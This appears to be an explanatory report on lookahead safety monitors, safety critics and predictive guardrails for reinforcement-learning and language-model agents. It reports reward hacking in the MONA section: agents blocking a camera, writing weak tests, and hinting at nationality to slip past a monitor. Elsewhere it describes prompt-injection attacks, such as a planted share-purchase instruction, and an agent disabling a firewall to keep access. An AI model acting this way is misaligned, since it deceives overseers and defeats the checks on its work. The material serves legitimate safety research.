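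The discount factor limits how early a critic can warn of harm. The table shows what a perfect critic would output for the belt robot, which stays on at the gap in 30% of cases.

| Action | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on at move 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Stay on at move 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Any action at move 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Any action at move 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

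If the monitor blocks any action with an estimate above 0.2, then with γ = 0.9 it lets the robot use the belt but blocks it from staying on at the gap. With γ = 0.7 it first blocks an action at move 3, when the robot can no longer escape. A discount factor close to 1 avoids this, but in practice it can make the critic rate too many places as dangerous. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, mapped the estimates of critics trained to keep an agent away from walls. As they raised the discount factor, the high-risk area around each wall widened until it covered so much of the map that the critic could hardly distinguish safe places from dangerous ones.

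### Why critics err in unfamiliar states

A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. Suppose the training data contain no robots between the rails, and the network gives those states a risk of 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the equation then sets the risk of staying on at the gap to 0.018. This estimate can be wrong even if the data include thousands of records of robots at the gap, because it depends on states missing from the data.

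*Learning to be Safe* gives conditions that would exclude such errors. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays within a limit ε if the critic is exact for every state and action in its training data and those data cover everything the agent will meet later. They also assume that any step that can lead directly into an unsafe state does so with a probability above ε, so the proof does not cover rarer accidents. They leave the handling of unfamiliar states to future work.

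The mixture of policies in the data can cause the opposite error. Early in training an agent acts almost at random, so an accident may soon follow even a careful action. To avoid rating the careful action as unsafe, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic to estimate risk for an agent whose actions the critic itself restricts. If the critic does not allow the belt robot to stay on at the gap, the robot will always get off, so stepping on the belt has no risk.

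Some designers prefer a critic that errs towards caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains one to overestimate the probability of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate. Approximate model-based shielding also has two critics but uses the lower estimate.

### Results with critics alone

Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent practise where failures do little damage, then gave it a harder task with the critic already in place. During practice, the agent favoured actions just below the risk limit, which gave the critic the most information about where actions become unsafe. In the new task, the agent discarded any action above the limit. If no action remained, it took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

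A simulated four-legged robot with a critic, which had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second, fell in about 5% of attempts while learning to walk at 0.4. A robot without a critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walk around them, and it fell in 1% of attempts. It walked around the pits when the risk limit was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when the limit was 0.2. In the third task, a simulated hand had to turn a cube. The agent with a critic dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but the agent without one did the task better.

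In Recovery RL, the separate recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds the limit. Because accidents were scarce, Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some deliberately. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in different parts of the map and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm must pull out one block without toppling the others, they recorded 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Without this preparation, the method did much worse.

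In six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best earlier method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it achieved three times as many, though each method had only three runs.

In most tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a critic could call a human supervisor instead. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that relied on the critic alone. The researchers suspect that planning made up for some of the critic's errors, so simulation may help an agent escape danger even when a critic is enough to detect it.

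### Reading the plan of an agent that plans

Some agents already look ahead to choose their actions, so a monitor could read their plans instead of making its own predictions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this approach with simulation in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player runs out of things to try.

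They trained four agents on 25 million steps each:

- MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search in a learned world model.
- Thinker also has a world model, but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC has no world model. Its network processes each position several times before acting, and it plays better with more time, which suggests that it plans internally.
- IMPALA has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

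A separate network, the predictor, had to forecast the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. The predictor also had to forecast whether the agent would stand on a certain empty square within five steps. The researchers picked this square at random and painted it blue, which made no difference to the game.

In the first experiment, the predictor received the current state and action, with or without information from inside the agent. For MuZero, that information was the line of play its search had visited most. With 50,000 steps of training data, adding this plan raised the share of correct five-action forecasts from 40% to 87%. The share did not reach 100% because MuZero searches again at every step and may choose a different action from the one it planned. Thinker's plans helped about as much. Access to the activations of DRC and IMPALA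 moderately improved forecasts of actions but did not improve forecasts of the event. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignored the blue square because it had no effect on their reward.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a world model for DRC and IMPALA and simulated each agent in it for five steps. The predictor forecast both actions and events better with these rollouts than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was nearly perfect, so the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one.

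They then made the world model worse by shrinking its network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no action, or showing the agent up to one square away from its true position. Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A planner can choose sensible moves in a model that gets many details wrong, but a simulated agent may behave strangely in a state it has never met. In one example, the small model let the agent push a box through a wall. Neither method consistently held up better at predicting the event. Knowing the agent's next moves is of little help if the model's predictions leave out the blue square, as the small model's sometimes did.

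The researchers tested plans on MuZero and Thinker but simulation on DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the agents. The study also covers only one game and a short horizon, and the event to be predicted, standing on a blue square, is much more common than an accident.

### Reading plans that an agent never writes down

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activations helped because they contained a plan or because they were an easier description of the board. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that the activations do contain a plan. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the activations at each square's position. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction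 in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes that received only the board.

Together, the probes' outputs form a map of arrows, most of which connect boxes to targets. In some levels, the map first showed a direct route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

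A probe can detect information that a network contains but does not use, so Bush and colleagues altered the activations to write a different plan into the network. In levels with a short route and a long one, the agent normally took the short one. Changes to the last layer made it walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

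*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) showed that a monitor of such an agent may not need probes. The memory of the paper's DRC network consists of 96 grids, called channels, with one value for each square of the board. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means that the agent or a box will move from it in a particular direction. Some channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others store later moves, up to the end of the episode. Changing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for changes based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

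A Sokoban monitor could check such a map for a push that would trap a box in a corner, long before the agent makes it. The monitor would have to allow for changes of plan. In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and the network settled on one only after the first move. The blue square raises a more serious problem. If an agent's reward doesn't depend on a harm, its plan may not represent that harm, even though the planned moves lead to it. The monitor could run the planned moves through its own model, which would need to follow only one path if nothing happens by chance.

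So far, this evidence comes almost entirely from one type of network in one game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

### Which method suits which monitor?

| Method | Work before each action | Training data | If the agent's policy changes | What a person can inspect |
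|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | One rollout to thousands | None with an exact simulator, otherwise recorded steps | Put the new policy into the rollouts | A predicted sequence of events |
| Episode classifier | A few milliseconds in SMARLA | Complete episodes, including failures | Record new episodes | A probability |
| Safety critic | One pass through a network | Single steps, including failures | Retrain, partly on old records | A risk estimate |
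| Explicit plan | Little, since the agent has already searched | Little or none | The plan changes too | Intended moves and expected results |
| Activations | One simple calculation per square | Activations matched with later moves | Check the probes again | A map of intended moves |

Methods that do not simulate the future are faster. Some monitors for language-model agents also calculate the risks in advance. *ProbGuard* (2025) and *SafetyDrift* (2026) sort situations into a few abstract states, learn how often one leads to another, and use these frequencies to calculate the probability of a violation from the current state. *SafetyDrift* reports that its complete check takes under 0.001 milliseconds, but that figure can hardly include the 15% of steps for which the monitor has to ask a language model to classify the action.

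Simulation adapts best to a new policy. If further training doubled the belt robot's chance of staying on at the gap from 30% to 60%, rollouts with the new policy would show the higher risk immediately, but a critic would give the old estimate until someone retrained it. Retraining could reuse the old records, because what follows from an action in a given state has not changed. A classifier of whole episodes can't reuse them, because its labels describe how the old policy's episodes ended. SMARLA can fail even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If developers doubled every reward, the agent could act as before, but its Q-values would double and most states would move to different groups.

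A person deciding whether to stop an agent needs to know what the monitor predicts will happen. A rollout that shows the robot passing the gap and falling at move 6 can be wrong, but an operator can check it against the actual belt. A risk estimate of 0.59 gives the operator no predicted events to check. Zolfagharian and colleagues could explain their monitor's alarms only by comparing them with the agent's movements afterwards. In one highway episode, for example, the estimated risk rose as the car sped toward a slower one.

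A critic could also quickly select which actions the monitor simulates, and the simulation would give the operator a sequence of events to inspect. Unlike a check of the next state, a critic can flag an action whose harm occurs many steps later, but only if it has learned to predict that harm.

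## Can lookahead be used in training instead of at run time?

A run-time monitor has to look ahead before every action. With Goodall and Belardinelli's 512 rollouts of 15 steps, it simulates 7,680 steps per decision. Developers can instead use lookahead during training, so that the agent learns to avoid delayed harm and then needs only its policy network to act. Thomas and colleagues point out that planning at run time may be too slow for real-time robot control. Training one of their agents took up to 72 hours on a single graphics card, but choosing an action afterwards takes one pass through a small network.

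The drawback is that nothing checks the policy's actions after training. Suppose the belt robot learned in simulation to use the belt as a shortcut and get off at the gap, and someone later closes the gap with a new rail. A monitor whose simulator includes the rail would reject the step onto the belt. Without that monitor, the policy would probably still step on, unless its training had included closed gaps.

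Training behind a shield does not make the finished policy safe either, as the *Snake* agents showed. One likely reason is that the shield kept them from experiencing collisions. A world model or simulator lets an agent experience the consequences of its mistakes without causing real damage.

### Penalties for imagined violations

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, penalises violations that occur in a world model. It relies on the earlier assumption that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, *D*.

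To calculate the penalty, they treat a violation as permanent, so the agent receives −*C* at every step from then on. An action that makes harm inevitable can at best earn the highest reward, *r_max*, for *D* steps and −*C* forever after. A safe action can at worst earn the lowest reward, *r_min*, forever. The safe action therefore has the higher return if

*C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴰ − r_max*

The table applies this condition to rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99. The last column converts the endless series of penalties into an equivalent single penalty of *C* / (1 − γ) at the moment of harm.

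| Delay before harm | Most the agent can earn first | Penalty per step must exceed | Single penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 99.3 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty grows with the delay not only because of discounting but also because it has to outweigh more reward.

A large penalty can make learning harder. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained a standard agent to collect apples near a cliff edge, with a reward of 1 per apple. The agent learned the task with a penalty of 1 for falling, but training did not converge with a penalty of 5 or 10.

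The formula assumes that the agent has an accurate world model. To allow for errors, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, which always includes the real one. The agent assumes that the worst state in the set will occur. They prove that if some action is still worth at least *r_min* / (1 − γ) under this assumption, the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, and the guarantee then doesn't apply.

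They also sketch an extension to worlds with chance, in which an action counts as unsafe if its lowest achievable risk is at least *p*. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty can satisfy the condition they derive. The condition requires *qγᴰ* to be greater than *p*, where *q* is the minimum probability that an unsafe action leads to harm within *D* steps, but they note that *q* cannot exceed *p*. If *p* is 10%, for example, an action with a 9.9% risk counts as safe and one with a 10% risk as unsafe, but a larger penalty lowers the value of both by nearly the same amount.

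The experiments used four simulated robots that earned reward for moving forward. Three of them committed a violation by falling over, and the fourth by touching the ground with its head. The program repeatedly collected real experience, retrained several world models on it, and simulated 10 steps from recorded states. It set *C* by the formula, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. About 90% of the experience in each policy update was simulated.

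Over five runs per method, the agents earned returns similar to or higher than those of agents trained with Recovery RL and other methods based on safety critics, with a fraction of the violations. The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as fast but caused more violations. Raising *C* to a higher fixed value reduced violations further but slowed the growth of reward. These results don't test the guarantee, because the program averaged over its world models instead of assuming the worst case, which Thomas and colleagues found too cautious for exploration.

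Some later methods adjust the penalty automatically. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the necessary penalty from the rewards and values it observes while learning. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a penalty where the world model is uncertain and adjusts the penalty's weight according to the costs in the real environment.

### Imitating a search that avoids bombs

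An agent can also learn from a search algorithm's choices. In *Pommerman*, a game based on *Bomberman*, players use bombs to destroy wooden walls and kill each other. A bomb explodes 10 steps after a player places it, and the flames can kill that player too.

*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a player who places a bomb on a typical starting board and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying. The chance of surviving five such bombs is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about 2 million) sequences of moves leads to safety. Agents therefore often learn never to place a bomb, which avoids these deaths but leaves them no way to attack.

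To guide the agent, the researchers ran 24 copies of the game in parallel, all training one shared network. In most copies the network chose the moves. In at least one, Monte Carlo tree search chose them, using 75 or 150 rollouts per move. The program also trained the network to predict the search's choices. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019), a second study with the same method, reports that the search tree was at most 25 moves deep, which is more than the bomb's delay.

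Kartal and colleagues tested the method on a small board with two players. Against an opponent that never moved, agents with guidance learned much faster than agents without it. Against a rule-based opponent that was good at avoiding explosions, the guided agents also had better policies after three days of training. When the search controlled one copy, 75 rollouts per move worked better than 150. They suggest that the faster search helped because it produced more examples early in training. With 150 rollouts, having the search control three copies worked better than one, but six worked no better than three.

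The search alone was better at staying alive than at winning. In 200 games against the motionless opponent, with 75 rollouts per move, it won 88, killed itself in 4 and tied 108. Against the rule-based opponent, it averaged −0.23, compared with −0.27 for an agent trained without guidance. The guided agents did better than both, so imitating the search did not limit the network to the search's level.

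The evidence for safety is indirect because the learning curves show reward, and the studies do not count how often the trained agents killed themselves. Each curve averages only three runs. The method needs a simulator, and the one for *Pommerman* was so slow that 10,000 rollouts would have taken hours. After training, the network chooses its moves without search, even in corridors unlike those it has seen.

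### A critic from a better simulator

Some designers have two simulators, an accurate one that is too slow to use before every action and a fast one that leaves out details. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) uses the accurate simulator to train a safety critic in advance. The agent still plans with Monte Carlo tree search in the fast simulator, but the critic removes dangerous branches from the tree.

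During training, the planner maximises reward minus λ times cost in the accurate simulator. Varying λ from round to round produces both cautious and reckless behaviour, and so many examples close to the permitted limit. A group of networks is trained on all of these examples to predict future cost. The process repeats until the planner, with the critic's help, stays within the limit.

At run time, the planner removes an action *aₜ* if

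*c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁ + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) > limit*

where the first terms are the costs already on the path through the tree and *Q* is the critic's estimate of the cost still to come. The tree can therefore leave out a branch without simulating the harm at the end of it.

If the critic's networks disagree too much about an action, the planner discards their estimate and keeps the branch. Latent safety filters instead treat uncertainty as a hazard. Parthasarathy and colleagues' tests show the danger of discarding uncertain estimates. With a strict standard for agreement, the planner discarded most of the critic's predictions and exceeded the cost limit. A looser standard kept it within the limit.

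An experiment tested the method with a wrong planning model, using an 8 × 8 grid with an unsafe region between the start and the goal. One route passed through eight windy squares at the top, where the wind pushed the agent down with a probability of 0.3.

| | Probability of a push by the wind |
|---|---|
| Real environment | 0.3 |
| Simulator used to train the critic | 0.25 |
| Simulator used for planning | 0 |

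Over 100 episodes, the agent with the critic always took the other route and never entered an unsafe square. An earlier method, CC-MCP, which estimates cost with the planning simulator, used both routes and sometimes entered unsafe squares. It failed even with about a million planning iterations per decision, compared with 512 for C-MCTS, because the planning simulator has no wind and more search cannot correct for that. The comparison mainly shows the value of the better simulator, which CC-MCP did not use.

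In another task, a rover had to collect valuable rocks while limiting its use of a noisy sensor. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, C-MCTS earned an average reward of 11.0 with 1,024 iterations, while CC-MCP earned 9.8 with about a million. The researchers then trained the critic in simulators that overstated the sensor's accuracy. When the error was up to 32.5%, the critic relied too heavily on the sensor, which led to more violations than when the error was up to 11.7%.

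### Asking people about imagined behaviour

All the methods so far need a rule or cost function that identifies harm. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead ask a person to judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a world model learned from recorded experience and a rough reward model. It then generates four kinds of behaviour for the person to label as good, unsafe or neutral:

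- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal that the reward model overrates something harmful.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger that ordinary experience rarely contains.
- Behaviour about which several reward models disagree.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before.

The program retrains the reward model on the answers and generates new examples until the person is satisfied. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-reward examples hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for ways to drive it off.

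Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on a navigation task in which the agent started far from a trap during training but close to it afterwards. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour from the training environment didn't learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the task made it easy to generate useful imagined examples, because the researchers wrote the world model by hand, a program gave the feedback in place of a person, and each example was a single jump to any point on the map.

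Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional game. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game to provide data for the world model. Judging imagined clips took another 10 hours. In the version with a cliff edge, this process caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent. Most of the remaining falls were the contractors' mistakes during exploration. The agent ate two of the three apples on average.

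ReQueST still used lookahead at run time in these experiments. The apple-collecting agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one and then planned again. The method moves the human judgement of danger, rather than lookahead, into training. However, Reddy and colleagues doubt that people could evaluate an agent that manages a public transit system or a long course of drug treatment.

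### Rewarding one step at a time

Training can also produce harm that builds up over several steps. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. For example, an agent may tamper with a sensor early in a task and collect undeserved reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive for such plans by training the agent only on the reward for its next action.

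MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the sum of present and future rewards, the agent learns to maximise only

*r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)*

where *r_I* is the immediate reward and *r_A* is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. If tampering with the sensor earns no approval, the reward it brings later does not reinforce it.

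Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first two, both methods used identical rewards and differed only in the number of steps over which they optimised the agent.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Correct but very simple tests, which poor programs could pass | Tests that covered the problem better, and better programs |
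| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the new text | To hint at nationality through the tone of the text | To decide without using nationality |
| An agent in a small grid must push one block into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole | To push in one block |

In the loan data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Agents with ordinary training got very high scores, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance fell sharply. MONA's agents did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change had no effect on them.

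The monitor's penalty may not have caused the agents to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used hints instead. They think the language model tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In the camera task, optimising the agent over a longer horizon (more steps) made it more likely to block the camera. With errors added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between the two training methods using neural networks.

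### Why simulated outcomes can spoil the approval

Basing the approval on a lookahead monitor's rollouts could bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a fixed copy of a language model made the decision, and the result determined the agent's approval. The hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of the text.

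When approval is based on an overseer's own prediction, the agent is rewarded only for what the overseer can see a reason for. The more approval depends on simulated outcomes instead, the more scope the agent has for strategies nobody understands. If the overseer runs every plan in the real environment and passes on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollouts can still be useful for blocking an agent's actions, since training then doesn't reward the agent for changing what the rollouts predict.

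### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less measured reward than one with ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

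The overseer's ability doesn't strictly limit the agent's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the return an expert would expect after each action, perfect optimisation produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. If the approval reflects perfect foresight, the policy is optimal. They nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

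MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. It doesn't teach the agent about accidents that the overseer fails to foresee, either. If the belt robot stays on at the gap, its fall four moves later does not lower its reward for staying on. Ordinary training could eventually teach the robot to get off, but MONA can teach it this only if the overseer knows where the belt leads.

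### Whose foresight sets the limit?

| Method | Source of foresight | Lookahead left at run time | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for imagined violations | A learned world model | None | Hazards that the model does not predict |
| Imitation of search in *Pommerman* | A shallow search in the game's simulator | None | Dangers that the search overlooks |
| C-MCTS | An accurate simulator, through a critic | Tree search in a faster simulator | Hazards missing from the accurate simulator |
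| ReQueST | A world model and a person's judgement | Planning in the world model | Behaviour that the model cannot generate or the person misjudges |
| MONA | An overseer | None | Consequences that the overseer does not foresee |

Developers can also combine these methods with a run-time monitor. An agent that has learned to avoid most dangers proposes fewer unsafe actions, so the monitor intervenes less often. If training and monitoring use the same world model, the combination gives little extra protection against a hazard missing from that model. In the wind experiment, the critic made up for the planner's error only because the critic came from a different simulator.

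## How is lookahead applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a phone app or a command line. Researchers use the term "predictive guardrail" for a lookahead monitor on such an agent. This monitor predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the agent carries it out, whereas most guardrails judge only whether the action looks harmful now.

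In one example from *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an agent cleans up log files. Deleting them does no immediate harm, but a later audit can no longer trace what happened on the system. In another, an agent upgrades a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project may work, but system services that needed the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system.

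### What changes when the agent works through tools

The belt robot has four actions and an Atari player has at most 18, so a monitor can list them all. A shell command is free text, and ten lowercase letters alone can form about 141 trillion strings. Most of these are not valid commands, but a monitor still cannot try every command. It can check only those that the agent or another model suggests.

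Most of the state is also hidden. A guardrail may receive a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text description of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen), but not the contents of every file. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a graphics tool with version R580 of a driver and later plans to install version R590 to train a model. The new driver would break the graphics tool. To predict this, the guardrail has to connect the installation with the earlier task.

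Lookahead in a game emulator can try an action and then restore the saved game, but a language-model agent cannot undo a payment or a sent email. The guardrail therefore has to predict the effects of such actions without trying them.

The unsafe condition also changes from a short program to a written policy. A language model has to judge whether a predicted outcome breaks the policy, and it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Chen and colleagues found that their guardrail, SafePred, failed mainly when it could not distinguish a real threat on the screen from harmless text, which they attribute partly to unclear policies.

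### How SafePred predicts, checks and revises

SafePred works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from the operator's safety documents and merges duplicates. It adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes one or more actions.
3. A second language model acts as the world model. For each action, it receives the accessibility tree, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
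4. The world model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the task. The long-term prediction covers irreversible changes and obstacles to later steps.
5. The world model lists the rules that the action would break and explains why. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score.
6. If at least one action is within the risk limit, the agent carries out one of those. Otherwise the world model writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

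SafePred's world model predicts an action's likely long-term consequences directly, without a rollout of the screens in between. Chen and colleagues argue that chained predictions drift away from the real state and that an attacker could interfere at any step. In their tests, the agent proposed one action at a time, so SafePred made one prediction per proposal.

In one case, the agent had to write and test a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt. It gave this action a risk score of 0.8, above the limit of 0.7, because the agent would be guessing a credential that might later appear in a log. The agent followed the world model's recommendation, stopping at the prompt and waiting for the user.

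SafePred also blocks useless actions because of the general rule about the task. In another case, the agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog. The world model predicted that trying again would achieve nothing, and the agent switched to the bookmark manager. SafePred can therefore raise an agent's success rate as well as its safety.

### SafePred's results on immediate and delayed harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent based on GPT-4o, with Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and classed 44 of them as long-term risks, such as writing insecure code. They also used 84 web tasks from WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page for the agent to read. The comparison included HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against written policies without predicting their consequences.

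The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks. A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies.

| Guardrail | Long-term risk, of 44: complied / completed | Short-term risk, of 56: complied / completed | WASP, of 84: complied / completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 / 10 | 46 / 12 | 46 / 53 |
| General safety prompt | 44 / 1 | 51 / 15 | 65 / 46 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 / 3 | 52 / 21 | 78 / 64 |
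| SafePred | 44 / 11 | 55 / 24 | 82 / 82 |

Totals elsewhere in the paper imply that SafePred completed 11 of 44 long-term tasks, or 25%. The paper reports 35%, which is the completion rate for all 100 desktop tasks.

Without a guardrail, the agent already complied in 41 of the 44 long-term tasks, so there were only three violations to prevent. SafePred prevented all three. A general safety prompt did too, but with it the agent completed only one task. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction from SafePred, the agent complied in 41 tasks and completed 10, the same as without a guardrail. This suggests that the long-term prediction matters, but the evidence comes from very few tasks. The effect on prompt injection was much larger, but the harm there is immediate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain little delayed or cumulative harm.

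Chen and colleagues also tried six language models as the world model on the desktop tasks. Depending on the model, the agent complied in 92% to 99% of tasks and completed 19% to 38%, compared with 87% and 22% without a guardrail. The choice of world model affected the agent's usefulness more than its measured safety. Smaller models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. A small model trained on larger models' predictions reached 94% compliance and 23% completion. Its training examples came from OS-Harm, as did the test tasks, so this result does not show how well it would work on new tasks.

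SafePred raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) from about 133,000 to 248,000. SafePred and HarmonyGuard each roughly tripled the average time.

### How far ahead to predict

Other 2026 designs differ in how much of the future they describe. The guardrail in *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts one phone screen ahead. It first rejects openly harmful requests. Then, before each action, it describes the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. It uses words instead of an image because most visual details do not affect safety and take a lot of computation to generate.

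The guardrail correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. If it had to answer one such question at each of five steps, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 26% of the time.

One screen can still be enough for SeerGuard to stop a delayed harm. In one test, a post in a notes app contained an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares, and the agent's next action was to open a trading app. Opening the app spends no money, but SeerGuard classified the instruction as not coming from the user and stopped the agent. The same language model without Yu and colleagues' training let the agent continue.

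*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that looks one action further ahead. The guardrail runs on a server that supplies tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the agent calls a tool, the guardrail predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one action could cause a failure.

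The guardrail then removes the dangerous tools from the list that the agent receives next. For example, an agent with an administrator account might turn off a firewall to keep its access. If the guardrail removes the tool for turning off the firewall, the agent can open a single port instead. SafeMCP is thus a preemptive shield. A second check blocks any call that it predicts will lead to an unsafe state.

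Its definition of unsafe covers the point of no return. If *F* is the set of failures, the unsafe set *U* satisfies

*U = F ∪ {s : every available action leads from s into U with probability 1}*

On the conveyor belt, *U* would include every position between the rails. The paper defines *U* as the largest set that satisfies this condition, but the set of all states satisfies it, so *U* should be the smallest such set.

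The paper also states that every state outside *U* has an action with no chance of leading into *U*. This is true only if nothing happens by chance. If every action in a state carries a 1% risk of failure, the state lies outside *U*, but a guardrail that applied the standard exactly would have to remove every tool. Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold to avoid this kind of deadlock.

JANUS has the longest view of these designs. Its guard model, Vanguard, writes a short summary of how the rest of the run is likely to go and then uses it to reach a verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 75,180 partial runs, all from simulated tasks. For each one, the model wrote several summaries and then several verdicts per summary. The reward for a summary was

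*(1 − λ) × similarity to the actual continuation + λ × average score of its verdicts*

With λ = 0.5, a summary with a similarity of 0.6 and an average verdict score of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.7. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use and prompt injection, agents completed 68% of harmless tasks with the combined reward, compared with 35% when the reward was based on similarity alone and 39% when it was based on the verdicts alone.

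### What a written prediction adds

Xiong and colleagues also tested two variants of Vanguard, one without predictions and one that received the true future instead. The table gives the share of cases in which harm occurred. AgentLAB contains attacks that unfold over many turns, and LPS-Bench tests whether an agent notices dangers while planning a long computer task.

| Guardrail | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
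|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Vanguard, trained without prediction | 9.2% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Vanguard, prediction switched off at run time | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
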